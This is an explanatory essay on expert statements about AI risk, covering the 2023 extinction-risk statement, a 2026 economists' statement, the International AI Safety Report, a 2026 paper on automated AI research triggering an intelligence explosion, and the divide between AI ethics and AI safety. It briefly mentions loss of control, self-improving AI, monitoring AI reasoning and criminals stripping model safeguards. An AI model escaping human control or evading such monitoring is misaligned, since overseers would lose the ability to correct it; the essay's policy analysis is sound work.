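In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a 22-word statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The signatories did not have to agree on a probability, a date or a policy. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign as readily as someone who put it at 50%. A government that wanted to act on the statement would have had to decide for itself everything the statement left open.

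Economists issued a similar statement on 13 July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). It is only four sentences long (KSAT, 2026). The signatories warn that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They add that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes and build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

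Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reports that more than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and that the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The signers included Paul Krugman on the political left and Niall Ferguson on the right. Daron Acemoglu and Tyler Cowen both signed, despite arguing with each other that month about how much AI would raise productivity. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Bengio and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

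Axios attributes this breadth to the organisers' decision to keep the text "tight and vague". The criticism is fair, because someone who gives radically more powerful AI a 5% chance and someone who gives it 95% can both say that it "may" arrive. Poets&Quants (2026) notes that the organisers did not prescribe any policies. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

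The signatories' explanations also differ. Acemoglu wants to redirect AI research away from AGI, which he considers a plan to displace people from meaningful work. Korinek wants institutions ready before a transformation that may take only a few years, and Agrawal talks about redesigning political and economic systems. Some of the technology executives who signed alongside Acemoglu would presumably not support a proposal to stop funding AGI research. Economists in the 2025–2026 survey also disagreed with the public about a job guarantee, even though their forecasts were close.

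Some economists reject the statement, though, so it isn't empty. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed those who had steered nuclear power for destroying it. His objection concerns how well governments use power, so changing his estimate of AI's effects would not answer it, but a specific, limited proposal might.

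The statement's call for more research is easier to act on than its call for guardrails, but economists still have to agree on what to measure. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed each job is to AI. Some are based on what workers actually do with AI, and others on what AI could do in theory. Lichtenberg reports that the results differ most for the jobs people consider most at risk, including telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

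The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a specific policy, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely, and strong public support. About 134,000 people have signed. Anyone can tell whether a government has adopted the ban, so signing this statement commits people to more than signing the economists' statement does. But the ban would end only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe to build, and after years of debate they still disagree about how large the danger is.

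### Consensus on evidence, consensus on policy

The International AI Safety Report is a different kind of joint work, modelled partly on the reports that climate scientists write for governments. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. Bengio chairs the writing team, chose its senior advisers and oversees decisions about its content, according to StationLM's summary of a podcast about that edition. Governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say. The UK Government's list of contributors to the 2024 interim edition includes people from the United States, Chile, France and China.

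The writers summarise evidence and don't recommend particular policies, so contributors can accept the text without endorsing any plan for regulation. They also report disagreements instead of merging them into a single view. In the January 2025 edition, for example, they wrote that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A minister who reads this doesn't learn how many experts hold each view or how good their reasons are.

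The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may act too late. The report makes no recommendations, so readers have to decide how to balance the two dangers.

In September 2026, a group of more than 20 researchers recommended policies. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems could soon do most AI research, which could compress years of progress into months or less. The computer scientists in the group include Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto, Dawn Song, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Christoph Winter is a legal scholar, Hilary Greaves a philosopher and Korinek an economist. The group also includes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All of them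 wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

They propose three priorities for governments. The first is to find out how far companies have automated their research, using auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports. The second is to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, such as a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities and the power to shut down dangerous experiments. The third is to prepare society for the consequences, such as by making emergency plans for cyberattacks, mass unemployment and loss of control.

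Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the authors think an explosion is far from certain. They say that too little computing power, research tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns, or long training runs could prevent it. Philosophers and economists have raised much the same obstacles. The authors ask for preparation in case these obstacles turn out to be weak.

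This is stronger evidence of agreement between disciplines than the short statements, because the authors had to accept a detailed argument and a list of measures. But they chose to write together, presumably because they already shared much of the concern, and one or two people cannot represent a whole field such as law, philosophy or economics. Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

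Some of the three priorities would pass the threshold test more easily than others. Compulsory reporting is a small burden, and it would help settle a disagreement that came up at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some observers there took companies' use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both groups can want better data. A speed limit could delay medical and economic benefits, so a sceptic would need much more persuading to support one. Even supporters could disagree about how fast is too fast and who should decide.

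### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans. AI safety researchers focus on preventing failures in increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The two groups became openly hostile in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Many ethics researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from people the industry was already harming.

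The threshold argument is of little help here. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) explain in *Views on AI aren't binary* that many people in AI ethics consider the chance of uncontrollable AI negligible for the foreseeable future, so they wouldn't consider any costly measure against it justified. Ethics and safety researchers also tend to have different values. Safety researchers often want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethics researchers give more weight to people who are already disadvantaged, and would do so even if they accepted safety researchers' estimates of the risk.

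Yet Bristow and colleagues argue that sorting everyone into two camps is a mistake. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether recent systems are a real advance, and whether the power of AI companies threatens democracy. These three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the stereotypes of the two camps cover only two of them. Someone may think both that AI is advancing very fast and that its makers have too much power. People with such mixed views can explain each camp to the other, but not if the debate forces everyone to choose a side.

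The camps also share some policy goals. Neither trusts companies to regulate themselves, and both support many of the same rules, including assessments of a system's likely effects before people use it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which the two communities deal with each other:

- **Radical confrontation.** Each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it often turns into personal attacks that drive newcomers away.
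- **Disengagement.** Researchers avoid the subject, perhaps by saying that they prefer to concentrate on technical work. Friction falls, but stereotypes go unchallenged.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence.** The two groups attend the same conferences but sit on separate panels. One handles fairness and the other handles alignment, and nobody studies how the two interact.
- **Critical bridging.** They spell out where they disagree and work together on problems they share, for example by testing the same system for both kinds of harm.

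Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last approach and looked for shared problems in 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and most of the safety papers came from research groups and companies. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three types of risk and up to three types of remedy.

In the papers reviewed, ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of AI systems for signs of trouble, a method absent from the ethics papers. But both groups worry about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, malicious use and weak governance. A computer comparison of the texts also showed that the two literatures have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to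 ethics papers.

This last result may mean less than it seems to. The researchers point out that authors who write with AI may sound more alike. They also looked only at titles and abstracts, which show what people study but not what they want done about it. For instance, both fields want AI systems to be easier to explain, but an ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can use to appeal, while a safety researcher may want to read a system's internal workings to stop a failure before it happens. The first needs plain language for the public and the second needs specialist tools, so a regulator who promised "transparency" could satisfy one and do nothing for the other.

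Independent audits would be a more promising joint project. Auditors with access to a company's systems could test them for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. The two communities could support these audits without agreeing on which problem matters more, though they would have to face that question when someone set the auditors' budget.

On some choices, researchers can't agree even on what to do. Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may publish a powerful model for anyone to download. An ethics researcher may want outsiders to have the model so that they can check it for bias, while a safety researcher may fear that criminals will remove its safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think researchers need a way to recognise when such goals are incompatible and political negotiation has to take over. They also accept that confrontation is sometimes better, because a compromise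 can let companies look responsible without changing what they do.
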